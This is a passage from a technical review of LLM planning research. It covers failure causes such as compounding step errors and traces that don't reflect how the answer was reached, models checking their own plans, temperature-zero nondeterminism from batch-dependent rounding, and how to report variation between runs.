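The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because GPT-4 had a lot of help when it described actions for NL2Plan. It defined every action twice. An automatic checker found errors in 77.8% of the actions, mostly technical mistakes in the PDDL. A second instance of GPT-4 commented on 52.8% of the actions, although about a fifth of its advice was wrong. These corrections may have improved the results as much as considering each action separately did.

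Everyday knowledge also can't explain all the failures. The graph puzzle ISR has no everyday version, yet GPT-4 failed it every time. Replacing familiar words with random strings cut o1-preview's success rate on Blocksworld by more than half, so familiar names seem to help models more than they mislead them, at least where everyday knowledge is roughly right. The models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested wrote many illegal actions even though the prompts listed every rule. Everyday knowledge is most convincing as an explanation for tasks like the household chores, where the description is loose and a sensible person would break the same rule.

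### Small errors multiply

Rare errors can spoil a long plan even when nearly every sentence of the reasoning is correct. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets t steps right in a row with probability pᵗ. At 95% accuracy per step, a 12-step plan succeeds 54% of the time and a 40-step plan only 13%.

The same formula gives the length of task that a model can handle. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define the horizon H as the number of steps at which the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

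H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 12 steps | Success over 40 steps | Horizon for a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 13% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 89% | 67% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 693 steps |

An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is hard to see on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

Stechly and colleagues argued that mistakes in individual steps, accumulating over a long problem, could not explain why models failed their test on nested arithmetic expressions. The test contains only 118 different one-step problems, and five models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4-Turbo, solved all of them. If accumulating errors were the only cause of failure, models with perfect accuracy on single steps would also solve expressions of any length, but their accuracy collapsed on long ones.

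But a model that can do a step in isolation may not do it equally well in the middle of a long chain. In a nested expression, it also has to find the right pair of brackets and copy everything else correctly. Sinha and colleagues tested this kind of execution without the planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. The models were much more accurate when they only looked up numbers or only added than when they did both.

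Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't account for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Models made more mistakes as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this self-conditioning and also report it in more realistic tests, including the household simulator ALFWorld. An early mistake in a plan could therefore make later mistakes more likely.

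Training for reasoning changed this. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. Adding numbers is easier than planning because the model doesn't have to choose what to do next. But GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 actions, which would also be practically impossible at 95% accuracy per action.

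Compounding errors are a good explanation for failures late in long plans, especially by older models, but not for plans that break a rule at the first action. More than half of the invalid plans in the study by Armony and colleagues failed at that point.

### The written reasoning may not produce the plan

The three explanations so far assume that the plan follows from the reasoning, which may not be true. Researchers usually call the text that a model writes before its answer a trace. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and lead to the answer, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached the answer. A valid trace can be unfaithful, just as a student can work out an answer one way and write up a neater method afterwards. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, also separates validity from how well a trace works as an explanation, and argues that validity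 is the better evidence of reasoning ability.

Reasoning written in ordinary prose is hard to check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training traces recorded every step of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could replay a model's trace and find any illegal step. A second check tested whether the path itself worked. In one experiment, the models trained on mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, then attempted mazes with shorter and longer traces.

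| Length of the A* trace (tokens) | Correct paths (%) | Valid traces among the correct paths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 51.8 |

On the hardest mazes, nearly half of the correct paths came after an invalid trace. That figure is based on only about 80 correct paths, but the decline is clear.

The researchers then trained a model on traces that had the right form but belonged to other mazes. It found a correct path in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on correct traces. A model trained without traces found one in 10.0%, so writing a trace helped a great deal even when its content was irrelevant.

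Further training that rewarded only correct paths didn't reliably improve the traces either. In a model trained on a different type of maze, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid traces among them fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the other model trained on correct traces, validity rose slightly. Developers train many reasoning models in a similar way. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and the right format, whatever the trace contained.

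The content of a trace matters to a different degree in arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on word problems with up to 15 operations. The structure of each problem was known, so a program could check whether each step used the right quantities. The table shows the share of correct answers after training on different kinds of trace.

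| Training traces | 15 operations (%) | 23 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| From another problem | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 24.7 | 17.7 |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so on the hardest problems only the models with correct or partly correct traces did much better than guessing. The written steps clearly helped here, and traces from other problems were useless. The maze results may differ because a path is itself a list of steps, so the model can work through the problem as it writes the answer, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number. If that is the reason, results for plans should be closer to those for mazes, but neither study tests this.

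Puduppully and colleagues also found that, on the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers followed an invalid trace, even though every training trace was valid. More than half of those invalid traces had no fault in their form or arithmetic, and the error could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. In one of their illustrations, a step could use the number of manatees in a marsh where it needed the number of salivary glands in a manatee. Both numbers are 21, so the total is still correct.

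Larger models also depend on written steps. In the adding task, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six numbers in a turn when they had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, handled over 100. The idea that the trace is only decoration can't explain this difference. Puduppully and colleagues themselves warn against that idea, since a model may do useful computation that its trace doesn't show.

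People are bad at telling which steps in a model's reasoning influence later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured this influence and then asked people to pick the influential step. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

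Most of these experiments measure correct answers with invalid reasoning, but there is some evidence of the reverse, where the reasoning looks sound and the plan is invalid. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Llama and Qwen models answered questions in several steps, and a correct trace did not guarantee a correct answer. In the maze study, the checker's list of errors also includes a final path that differs from the one in the trace.

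How much this matters for zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting depends on how much the model writes besides the plan. When GPT-4 writes little else, as in the NL2Plan example, the reasoning and the plan can hardly differ. They can differ much more when a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens and then a separate plan, as it may do.

### Why readers miss the errors

Readers tend to fill the gaps in a plan. In the invented example, they would naturally assume that C goes back on the table, because a person would do that next. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues linked this habit to the lack of an agreed model of the domain. For example, it is hard to prove a plausible plan for a kitchen robot wrong when nobody has written down what the robot can do.

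Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that people look at parts of a long trace, see familiar phrases such as "aha" or "wait a minute", and assume that the rest is sound. They also describe a study in which training on DeepSeek-R1's long, wandering traces led to more accurate models than other traces did, although people rated the DeepSeek-R1 traces worst for clarity.

Reasoning can also look sound because the reader agrees with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust in the reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and they detected fewer errors when they trusted it more. Someone who already thinks a plan will work may therefore miss errors in the reasoning behind it.

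Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people assess answers they can't check themselves. High-school graduates judged answers to difficult science and mathematics exam questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and each participant saw eight answers with one of five kinds of explanation. The figures for correct answers come from the paper, and those for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy.

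| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.9 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1's full trace | 76.0 | 55 |
| A summary of the trace | 64.6 | 52 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75.0 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 47 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, but in their data the full trace made people much more willing to accept correct answers and barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. They define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, the group with no explanation did worst, at 47.3% against 41.9% for the group with the full trace. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers more than the full trace did. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points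 could be chance.

Even with the full trace, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They did so least often when they saw arguments on both sides, which suggests asking a model why its plan might fail. Plans may be easier to judge than exam questions, since a patient reader can work through the states by hand.

### How well models check their own plans

In early tests, language models were poor at checking their own work. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues had a language model check its own Blocksworld plans, and it approved many invalid ones. Other researchers found that GPT-4 sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones when they asked it to review its work on arithmetic and common-sense questions.

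Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results with a more precise request. After writing a plan, the model receives a second prompt with the definition of every action and instructions to go through the plan in order, checking each action's preconditions and writing down the resulting state. If it finds a fault, it tries again with the failed plan and the criticism added to the prompt. The process uses no outside program until VAL scores the final plan.

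| Model and task | Without self-checking (%) | With self-checking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld with 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld with 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Blocksworld with 3–5 blocks | 68 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Logistics with up to eight packages | 18.9 | 32.8 |

These results support the idea that models often fail because they don't track the state. The same model that wrote an invalid plan could often find the fault when prompted to write down the state. Bohnet and colleagues think planning suits self-checking better than general reasoning does, because the rules are explicit and a model can apply them one action at a time. Without those rules in the prompt, a model could approve an invalid plan because it checks the plan with the same mistaken understanding of the domain that it used to write it.

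The gains from self-checking depend on the model and the task. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, didn't improve on Blocksworld. After checking, most of the harder Logistics plans and about one in ten of the smallest Blocksworld plans were still invalid. Taking the majority verdict of five separate checks brought Gemini's Blocksworld results close to what it achieved with a perfect validator. The main planning prompts included solved examples, so the study doesn't show how much self-checking would add to a zero-shot prompt.

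A different model can check the plan instead. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) describes a judge model that reviews household plans and comments on them in plain language. The judge caught a large share of the faulty steps without worked examples or formal logic. A high detection rate is useful only if the judge doesn't also reject many good steps, so researchers have to report both rates.

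Bohnet and colleagues used models from October 2024, but reasoning models now often check their plans without a second prompt. Kambhampati and colleagues reproduce part of DeepSeek-R1's trace for an obfuscated Blocksworld task, in which "Harmony" means that the hand is empty. R1 lists each action's prerequisites, notes which facts earlier actions have removed, and rechecks a step after expressing doubt about it. A useful test would give 2026 models the separate checking prompt after such a trace and count how many invalid plans it still catches.

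## Why do outputs differ between runs at temperature zero?

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, so a plan that was valid on one run may be invalid on the next. The main cause is rounding error, which varies with how many other requests the server is handling. This matters for baselines because researchers often run them at temperature zero, as Kojima and colleagues did, and expect the same output every time.

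### What temperature zero should do

Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If yᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Dividing one token's probability by another's removes the sum:

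pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((yᵢ − yⱼ)/T).

If token i has the higher logit, this ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. The token with the highest logit therefore ends up with all the probability. The table shows this for an invented vocabulary of three tokens.

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 51.2% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| B | 4.9 | 46.3% | 26.9% | 0.005% |
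| C | 2.0 | 2.5% | about 0% | about 0% |

Logits can't be divided by a temperature of zero, so the software picks the token with the highest logit instead of sampling at random. The same prompt should give the same logits and so the same first token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process, so every later token should match too.

Decoding at temperature zero is guaranteed to give the same output on every run only if the logits are exactly the same each time. It always selects the token with the highest logit, so when the top two tokens are close, a tiny change in the logits can change the output.

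### Why the logits change

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. They round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

- (1,230 + 4) + 4 gives 1,230, because the computer rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 both times.
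- 1,230 + (4 + 4) gives 1,240, because the computer rounds 1,238 up.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same total.

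Computing a logit involves many long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many cores, and how it divides the work determines the order of addition. A common explanation for varying outputs is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order to the scheduling of parallel threads.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, argues against this explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time, although many cores work in parallel. The calculations that a model needs to produce text rarely add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. He's explanation is that the size of the batch changes:

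1. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. In a large batch, there is enough work for each core to calculate whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add up the parts.
3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, so the logits come out slightly different.
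4. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, this small difference can reverse their order.

The same prompt can get different answers at busy and quiet times because the output depends on what other requests the server is handling, which users can't control. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. The problem also affects servers that run on other kinds of processor.

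Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie. In one run, the model chose "know" (49.75% probability) over "have" (43.91%). In another run with the same preceding text, it chose "have" (46.65%) over "know" (46.64%).

### Which tokens are most sensitive

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities themselves vary. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, running each test prompt 50 times alongside other prompts in batches of 2 to 16. For each token, they compared the probabilities of the ten most likely candidates across runs. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1.

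The logits vary by similar amounts whatever the probability, so this pattern follows from the softmax formula. With two tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. That is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but about 0.01δ when p is 0.99.

At temperature zero, a small change in the probabilities changes the output only if the top two tokens are nearly tied, as "know" and "have" were. If one token leads by 70% to 30%, the model still picks it after its probability moves by a few points, even though that probability is in the sensitive range. At higher temperatures, any change in the probabilities can affect which token the model draws.

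The variation was about the same for all the models and GPUs that Fu and colleagues tested. They suggest that some models give less consistent answers because they more often assign similar probabilities to competing tokens or write longer responses. If so, researchers could estimate how unstable an answer is from the token probabilities in a single run.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Yuan and colleagues also changed the number and type of GPUs, while Fu and colleagues always used one GPU at a time.

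### Why long chains of thought are more exposed

Once two runs differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts, so the outputs can diverge further even without more rounding differences.

Longer answers are more likely to differ between runs because each token is another chance for a change. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 100-token answer would come out the same 99% of the time and a 10,000-token answer only 37% of the time. In practice, the risk is concentrated at tokens where the top candidates are nearly tied.

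Yuan and colleagues compared two reasoning models with two ordinary ones on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. They ran each model at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 set-ups in BF16.

| Model | Accuracy (percentage points) | Length of answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
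| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 119 |

In FP32, all of these figures were zero or too small to matter. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the first model's answers diverged on over 90% of the problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32.

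The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the ordinary ones only 2,048, which partly explains the large difference in length. With 30 problems, a single changed answer moves accuracy by more than three percentage points. Repeated runs on a single server would probably vary less than the table shows, because the hardware changed between set-ups.

A zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt is more likely than a direct prompt to produce different text on a second run, because the model writes more. The plan may still be the same, since differently worded explanations can lead to the same actions.

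### How often answers change

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, were among the first to measure variation between runs across several models. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero, a fixed random seed and no request for a chain of thought. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

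The wording changed much more often than the answers. On a logic task with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but its full response was identical for only 36.8%. It was less stable on college mathematics, where it chose the same option every time for only half of the questions and never gave ten identical responses. Longer responses were generally less consistent.

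Atil and colleagues used models hosted by other companies, so they could only guess at the cause. They suspected techniques that speed up servers, including batching. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without those techniques, the results were deterministic.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the batching explanation more directly in 2025. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

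All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

The company then replaced the model's kernels (the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU) with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 responses were then identical. This is strong evidence for the batching explanation, because the model, prompt and temperature stayed the same. The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, though, so it isn't a general estimate of how much outputs vary.

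### What deterministic inference costs

Batch-invariant kernels can't use some of the optimizations that make servers fast. For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to divide the work the same way for every batch size, even when another way would be faster. Thinking Machines Lab found that this made the multiplications about 20% slower.

Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, is harder to fix because its sums have more terms as the text gets longer. Software often splits these sums into as many parts as it needs to keep the GPU busy. The batch-invariant version uses parts of a fixed size instead. For example, it splits 1,000 earlier tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232, regardless of how many requests are running.

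In a test with Qwen-3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced the deterministic version's time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software took.

Later estimates of how much determinism reduces throughput (the amount of text a server produces per second) vary widely. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) estimates a loss of roughly 33%, and *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 requests in a batch needed a deterministic answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

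The last two papers also propose methods with less overhead. CoRun pads batches to standard sizes so that the ordinary kernels add numbers in a consistent order. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, checks it periodically against a deterministic calculation and goes back if the two disagree. Only requests that need determinism require this extra computation.

### Which systems offer it now

Two widely used open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, now have a deterministic setting. In vLLM it is a batch-invariant mode. SGLang's developers built their deterministic mode on the work of Thinking Machines Lab and announced it in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

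These modes don't yet work perfectly for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them on two small models and checked whether the logits matched bit for bit. The tests changed the batch, how the server divided up a long prompt, whether it calculated a position while reading text or while writing it, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. The table shows how many comparisons matched. FA3 and Triton are alternative implementations of attention.

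| Server and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, batch test (of 296) | Llama 3.1 8B, all tests (of 784) | Gemma 3 4B, batch test (of 296) | Gemma 3 4B, all tests (of 784) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 177 | 282 | 70 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 296 | 784 | 193 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 784 | 242 | 447 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 156 | 269 | 81 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 784 | 206 | 291 |
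| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 402 | 256 | 338 |
| Vosti | 296 | 784 | 296 | 784 |

Three of the four deterministic set-ups matched every time on Llama, but none did on Gemma, even when only the batch changed. A mismatch doesn't always change the text, because the same token may still rank first. But anyone who relies on one of these set-ups should test it with their own model by sending the same prompt many times while the server is busy.

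Vosti is the researchers' own server. They wrote computer-checked proofs that its logits depend only on the text, not on how the server schedules the work. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either server's ordinary mode.

Companies that offer their models over the internet generally promise less. Anthropic warns in its API reference that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero. Cohere, however, says on its *Temperature* page that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". The softmax formula supports that claim in theory, but in practice Cohere's servers would also have to add numbers in the same order every time. Didenko and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that hosted services offered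 no guarantee of determinism.

### Other reasons why outputs change

Different GPUs can give different results even when the batch is the same, because the software chooses different kernels for each type and the chips round differently. Batch-invariant kernels don't solve this. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, wrote kernels that add in the same order on every GPU. In their tests, the model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation, gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia hardware. Their kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method from Yuan and colleagues, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, making rounding differences too small to change most answers.

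Cooper and colleagues also found a simpler cause in the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2. It inserts the current date, so the prompt changes at midnight. In tests that ran over two days, this alone made answers appear to differ between GPUs for up to 37.6% of the prompts. Saving the complete prompt, including any text the software adds, would reveal such a change.

The model itself may also change. OpenAI lists one model under both a general name, gpt-5.1, and a dated one, gpt-5.1-2025-11-13. A general name can later refer to a newer version without any change in the user's code, so the dated name is safer for research. However, OpenAI plans to shut down both on 1 April 2027. Anthropic uses names that have no date but still refer to a fixed version, such as claude-opus-5. Fu and colleagues also cite research on detecting whether a provider has secretly replaced a model with a cheaper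 version. Researchers can avoid these problems by keeping their own copy of an open model.

Users can't set the temperature to zero on many recent models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus models from 4.7 to 5 return an error for any temperature other than the default. The guide adds that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a similar error from GPT-5 mini, which accepts only a temperature of 1. For GPT-5.1 and later models, the software company Braintrust advises developers to send a temperature only when reasoning is turned off.

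At a temperature of 1, the model chooses tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so its answers to the same planning prompt would vary even if the logits did not change. On a private server, researchers can fix the seed of the random number generator, but this makes the answers repeatable only if the logits are also deterministic.

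## How much do planning results vary between runs, and how should they be reported?

When researchers repeat a test, the total score usually changes by only a few percentage points, but the share of tasks whose result changes can be much larger. Planning studies often run each task once, so readers can't see either effect. Many also use few tasks, which can add more uncertainty than the variation between runs.

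### Same text, same plan or same verdict

Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding and described their zero-shot results as "therefore deterministic", which would mean that a second run gives the same results. They also ran each few-shot experiment once, with a fixed seed, to keep the comparison fair.

However, while developing NL2Plan, Gestrin and colleagues noticed that it wrote different domain and task descriptions for the same input, even at temperature zero. The zero-shot chain-of-thought baseline's reasoning also changed between runs, but they wrote that its plan "seems to remain static". NL2Plan has more opportunities to diverge because it uses far more tokens and each step builds on the previous step's output.

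The remark about the baseline is weak evidence because it is a single sentence about early testing in one domain, Logistics, and does not include the number of tasks or runs. It also may not apply to the model behind the published scores, because Gestrin and colleagues developed NL2Plan's prompts with GPT-4-1106-preview and ran the final evaluation on a different version of GPT-4.

The distinction it draws is still useful. Two runs can produce the same text, the same plan (identical actions in the same order) or only the same verdict, meaning the validator accepts both plans or rejects both. These invented responses show the difference on the three-block task, in which B starts on A and the goal is C on A on B.

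| Run | Opening sentence | Plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "B is on A, so B has to move first." | The six-action plan | Valid |
| 2 | "Start by clearing A." | The same six actions | Valid |
| 3 | "Start by clearing A." | Picks up C and puts it back down, then the same six actions | Valid |
| 4 | "A goes onto B, then C onto A." | Only the last four of the six actions | Invalid |

Runs 1 and 2 produced the same plan with different text, and runs 2 and 3 produced different plans that got the same verdict. Identical text always contains the same plan, and identical plans always get the same verdict as long as the script that extracts the plan can read both responses. If a model changes its formatting and the script fails, a plan that passed in one run can count as a failure in another.

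Runs can also agree on the verdict because the model usually fails. If a model solves a task with probability p on each run, independently of other runs, two runs get the same verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 50% when p is 0.5, but about 90% when p is 0.05. A baseline's success rate depends only on the verdicts, but someone who has to predict what a robot will do needs the plan itself to be stable across runs.

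### What repeated runs show

The order of actions seems to vary much less between runs than the wording around them. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, using ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which produced 1,140 traces.

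Yagubyan measured how similar the order of tools was in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, agreed less, averaging 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

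Model-task pairs that used tools in a similar order across runs (similarity of at least 0.90) gave correct results 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the other pairs. Agreement on the tools' arguments had no clear relation to success, but that probably doesn't carry over to classical planning. Two differently worded searches can find the same email, whereas "stack A on B" and "stack B on A" are different actions, and usually at most one of them is right. Yagubyan did no runs at temperature zero, so the results include the effects of deliberate random sampling.

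Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, measured variation between runs at temperature zero. The study's system divides a data-processing job among several language-model agents, which write and run code. Khurana ran the system three times on the same 100 database queries with each of three models.

| Model | Queries solved in each run | Standard deviation (points) | Queries whose result changed |
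|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56, 51, 50 | 3.2 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 60, 60, 64 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68, 70, 70 | 1.2 | 7 |

Khurana concluded that a single run is representative to within four points. That fairly describes the totals, in which most changes to individual queries cancel out. DeepSeek solved 60 queries in both of its first two runs, yet the published counts for eight types of query show that at least four queries went from failure to success and at least four went the other way. These figures are only a rough guide to the baseline, because a pipeline with many calls to a model has more chances to vary than one planning prompt.

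Coding agents vary by similar amounts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, with two sets of supporting tools. At temperature zero, standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

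In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) ran each of ten household tasks from the ALFWorld simulator ten times. Their baseline was a zero-shot version of ReAct, in which the model chooses one action at a time and sees the result. With GPT-4o, it succeeded 60% of the time, and the standard deviation across runs of the same task averaged 0.31.

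On a scale where success is 1 and failure is 0, a task that always succeeds or always fails has a standard deviation of zero. If each of the ten tasks had succeeded 60% of the time, the average standard deviation would have been about 0.5. So GPT-4o was probably reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. Llama 3B's average was only 0.05 because it failed 97% of the time. When Byrd and colleagues added a classical planner and a check on each action's preconditions, GPT-4o succeeded in all 100 runs.

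Variation of this size doesn't have to change a study's conclusions. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, an October 2026 comparison of planning methods in text games, reports that across three repeats of one experiment with DeepSeek-Flash, the differences between runs were small next to the differences between methods. The researchers ran the other two models only once, for lack of time and money.

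### Solving more tasks or solving them more often

A success rate from repeated runs combines two things: how many tasks the model can solve at all, and how reliably it solves them. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, separate them with a simple formula:

success rate = achievement rate × solved-task consistency.

The achievement rate is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one run. Solved-task consistency is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. Suppose a model attempts three tasks five times each, solves one task in two runs, and never solves the other two. The achievement rate is 1/3, the consistency is 2/5, and the success rate across all runs is 1/3 × 2/5 = 2/15.

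GPT-4's zero-shot baseline in the NL2Plan study also had a success rate of 2/15, but from a single run of 15 tasks. GPT-4 may always solve those two tasks, or it may usually fail them and have been lucky. Consistency over a single run is 100% by definition, so the formula gives the same result in both cases.

Zambrano and colleagues tested models on 158 difficult web tasks, with five runs per task. When each model wrote its own list of subgoals and then carried it out, GPT-4.1-mini solved eight tasks at least once (an achievement rate of 5.1%) and succeeded in 42% of its runs on those tasks (its consistency). Qwen 2.5-VL 72B solved only four tasks (2.5%) but succeeded in 85% of its runs on them. Both models therefore succeeded in about 2.1% of all runs.

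The same calculation changes the picture of Khurana's results:

| Model | Average success rate (%) | Solved at least once (%) | Consistency on those queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 59 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 61.3 | 71 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.3 | 72 | 96 |

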